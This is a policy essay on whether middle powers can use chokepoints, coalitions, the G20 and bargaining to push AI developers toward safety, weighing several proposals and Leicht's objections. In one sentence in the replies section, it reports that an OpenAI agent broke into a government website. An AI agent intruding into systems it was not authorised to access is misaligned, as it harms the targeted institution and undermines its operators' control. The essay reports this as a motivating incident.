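If only four countries join, each is essential. The target can offer one of them slightly more than $1 billion to leave, and that country does better by accepting. The remaining three can no longer make the target comply, because refusing costs it $6 billion and complying costs $7 billion. If they see this and resume supplies, the target has paid just over $1 billion to avoid a $7 billion measure.

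A fifth member adds little protection. When all five are in the coalition, one can leave without changing the outcome and still benefit from the safety measure, so it will accept a very small payment to leave. The other four are then in the same position as they would be without a fifth member, and the target needs to pay only one of them $1 billion.

The coalition could discourage members from leaving by having each deposit slightly more than $3 billion, which it would lose if it left. The target would then have to pay the first country over $3 billion to leave and the second over $4 billion. Complying would be cheaper than paying that total of more than $7 billion. The members could also ask for less. If the safety measure cost only $900 million, a single country's $2 billion threat would be enough to make the target comply. To avoid complying, the target would have to buy off all five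 countries, and the last alone would want more than $1 billion, which is more than the measure itself would cost.

Real inducements would usually take other forms, such as lower tariffs, early access to a powerful model or a new defence agreement. The United States could already offer some of these through Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on secure AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in June 2026 after initial opposition from France. Brookings sees the membership of all three as evidence that countries fall back on American leadership when they have not built their own framework.

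The example leaves out what the members would lose by withholding supplies. If those losses were high, the target might ignore the threat even if every member had stayed. The deposits would solve the problem of bribes, but not the problem of members' own losses.

### Britain's G20 presidency

Diplomacy can offer countries a common rule so that none has to act first. The UK will preside over the G20, a group that includes all five jurisdictions, the United States and China, in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four principles:

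1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of dangerous tools.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts could be embedded inside AI companies, according to the transcript Byrne published. AISI will propose international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the UK takes over the presidency. The British government has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Its latest budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, strengthening cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

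These plans address some of the problems with pressure from a single country. If every large market required the same incident reports, developers could not avoid the rule by leaving one market. Britain has put the compact ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That postpones a confrontation with Washington, but it leaves British negotiators without a domestic rule to offer as a model.

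Chatham House has published several arguments for a British role. In July 2026, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* said that AISI gives Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy" and urged the government to pool technology with other countries. In August, *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* recommended "coalitions of the willing", including during the G20 presidency. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* argued that more middle powers now see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so.

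By December the emphasis had moved to the United States and China. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs both countries' support. This condition is hard to meet because the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its declarations. When the United States boycotted the G20's Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other members still adopted a declaration. But a compact without the United States would leave out the government with the most power over frontier developers.

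An earlier Chatham House (2026) paper on the deadlock in AI governance describes coordination as close to impossible under current conditions. It says a serious AI crisis may be needed before governments act, and recommends that they plan their response now. If that is right, a weak compact could still be useful, because after an accident governments would already have a text to strengthen and an agreement on who investigates.

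### Four other strategies

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that work on AI safety, have proposed much stronger pressure. They want middle powers to form a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would limit exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the coalition and stop importing their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, members would together tighten export controls, then impose sanctions, and finally isolate it completely from their economies. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right to self-defence.

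The agreement would take effect when its members represented at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. These thresholds are meant to keep countries from taking risks before the coalition is large enough to matter. The UK, the EU, Japan, Australia and South Korea have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 9 percent of its population. To reach 20 percent, they would need India to join, or several other populous countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

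The plan would pressure countries to join a separate inspection system, such as the one proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That agreement would restrict some AI research and take effect in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. An article in Persuasion argues that governments could enforce a ban because advanced chips depend on a narrow supply chain, largely in democratic countries. This makes new chips easier to track, but it would not persuade the countries that control the supply chain to accept an economic war.

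Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends almost the opposite. It expects American companies to build superintelligence first and wants middle powers to help the United States stay ahead of China. In return, these countries would get the same commercial access to frontier AI as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting secure data centres, buying shares in frontier developers and using so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive.

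Forethought thinks access might be enough to keep these economies strong. AI needs factories, workers and local expertise to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. But it accepts that the bargain needs a credible threat, and the only one it finds is that allies would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies if Washington refused access. Later, they might demand "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

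This strategy is mainly about sovereignty, and parts of it could make AI more dangerous. A real threat to supply China might speed up the race between the two superpowers. Forethought acknowledges that having more powerful states could lead to war or reckless competition, but also thinks these states might press for a slowdown. Governments could use the same bargaining to serve safety more directly if they asked for testing access along with commercial access.

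The Carnegie Endowment's proposal depends less on a single prediction. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy describe four possible futures that combine fast or slow progress with a large or small gap between the best models and cheap or open ones. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so other countries need something to bargain with. In the other three, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", progress is slower, the gap is smaller, or both.

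They argue that finding a chokepoint is useful in almost every future and most useful in the ones that threaten middle powers most. That is a good reason to protect ASML and Korean memory makers, but not necessarily to use the resulting influence for safety. A country may need the same bargaining power to get any access to frontier AI. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj proposes that allies pool their chokepoints to secure this access before they consider paying for a frontier lab. Even if that worked, the allies would still have to decide how much of their bargaining power to use to secure inspections.

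Canada could lead another coalition. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, AI policy specialists discussed a new authority over AI companies that would be separate from the United States and China, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. One adviser argued for building a coalition first, because "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development now. Canada has Yoshua Bengio and experienced researchers, but no frontier developer or chokepoint like ASML, so it would depend heavily on its partners.

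The same week, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly called for a US-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Even Canada might therefore not give a separate coalition its full attention.

### Leicht's case against pressure from abroad

Leicht thinks nearly all of these efforts are mistaken, because middle powers can no longer influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. The EU's data-protection law may have succeeded abroad because it met little resistance at first. The US government now watches closely for foreign rules that affect its companies, so Leicht expects it to resist earlier and more forcefully each time.

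Leicht is equally doubtful about treaties and the campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations. Some supporters hope red lines will be useful later, when AI risk gets more attention. Leicht answers that no American government would let other countries decide what it may develop at home, and expects little change even under a Democratic president.

The proposal from Conjecture and ControlAI illustrates the problem. Leicht admires its honesty about the force required, but says it gives members no way to back out and large rewards for defecting. The coalition example above shows how large those rewards could be. Leicht argues that if affecting AI development from abroad requires a plan like this, the whole approach has little chance.

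Leicht also believes that trying does harm. American opponents can describe safety rules as a European import, which undermines people who want similar rules in the United States. Open talk of using foreign laws to constrain American companies has made even harmless agreements look like a trap. Middle-power governments stop listening to advisers who seem willing to give up national interests for a global cause. Leicht cites the example of safety advocates who hesitated to support European computing projects because the projects might add another competitor to the AI race.

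This loss of credibility matters because Leicht thinks the same people could do a lot of useful work. Criminals and terrorists may attack rich middle powers first, since those countries have money to steal and may be slow to prepare. A European government can't easily change an American model, so it should pay for better cyber defences and protection against biological attacks. Some of the money could come from the defence budgets that European and East Asian countries are already increasing.

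The other danger is economic. If AI replaces workers in the United States, the American government can tax the companies that profit. In a middle power, the profits from replacing workers may go abroad, leaving the government with little to redistribute. Sudden differences in wealth and military strength could also make war more likely, or lead a frightened country to block chip supplies after all.

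In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) want middle powers to compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In an interview with Reed, Leicht gives medicine as an example. If AI designs new cures, someone still has to test them and build factories to make them, and a country that does this well will have something the AI companies need. Leicht accepts that middle powers might later use this position to influence AI development, but thinks they have to pursue their own interests first.

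### Replies to Leicht

Much of this case is persuasive against sanctions and sweeping treaties, but less so against modest measures. AISI can send a developer a list of flaws without provoking Washington, and a procurement rule is an ordinary condition of sale. After British lobbying, the US government reversed its September 2026 request to withhold models from AISI, so quiet diplomacy can get results on narrow questions.

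Public attention can help regulators as well as their opponents. Australia proposed its new regulator after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. The break-in gave the proposal a basis in national interest that voters could understand. Leicht's main political advice is to start from national interests. Incident reporting fits that advice because a government has its own reasons to want to know when a foreign company's agent has entered its computers.

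Resilience measures such as better hospitals and power grids would reduce the damage from many attacks, but no country can be confident of defending itself against a much more capable system that nobody controls. If that danger is serious, a middle power has a direct interest in how developers train their models. Leicht could reply that having an interest doesn't give a country influence, and that it may waste effort on a danger it cannot reduce.

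Some developers and their employees have themselves asked for rules. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training. He proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but opposes a general pause.

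Those demands overlap with Burnham's principles, which makes it harder to dismiss outside checks as a European obsession. Burnham said the companies had told him intervention was needed because development was accelerating without guardrails. But a company can support rules partly because they would restrain its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

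Amodei and the letter's signatories also directed their main requests to the US government. They support some of the measures that middle powers want, but may not want London or Brussels to impose them. The most direct evidence that they might comes from a participant at the Ottawa meeting, who said that staff at several frontier developers wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because those staff did not trust the American government to act in good faith. This account is anonymous and second-hand, so it shows at most that some employees hold that view.

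Leicht and supporters of outside influence may also disagree less than they appear to. Leicht advises Astralis Foundation, which planned to give around $10 million to projects on middle powers, including ways to use leverage to make AI safer. Its call for proposals also mentions quieter contributions, such as the AI safety research agenda that Singapore brought scientists from the United States, China and other countries together to write. Leicht may not agree with every project, but a country can build its strength and use some of it for safety.

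### Has pressure changed what developers do?

Some of the clearest documented cases of such pressure come from diplomacy. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which Britain and South Korea hosted, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, but Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs shortly before the Paris meeting. The timing is good evidence that the deadline mattered. It is weaker evidence of safer practices inside the companies, since each wrote its own rules.

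A threat to market access produced a faster change in Italy. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Four weeks later it restored the service with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The order clearly caused these changes, but they concerned privacy and children. The age check applied only in Italy, which supports the view that companies can meet some foreign demands without changing their products elsewhere.

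The evidence is more mixed for Grok. In January 2026, Elon Musk's company X limited the tool's ability to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation a few days earlier, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. But X also faced intense public anger and an investigation in California, so nobody can separate the middle powers' influence from these other pressures. X also applied some of its limits only in countries where such images were illegal.

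AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic comes closest to the dangers that most concern frontier testers. The companies have said they repaired safeguards against serious misuse after cooperating with AISI, without any publicly known threat. The cases of open pressure concern documents, privacy and offensive images, and no company in those cases delayed a frontier model or changed how it trained one.
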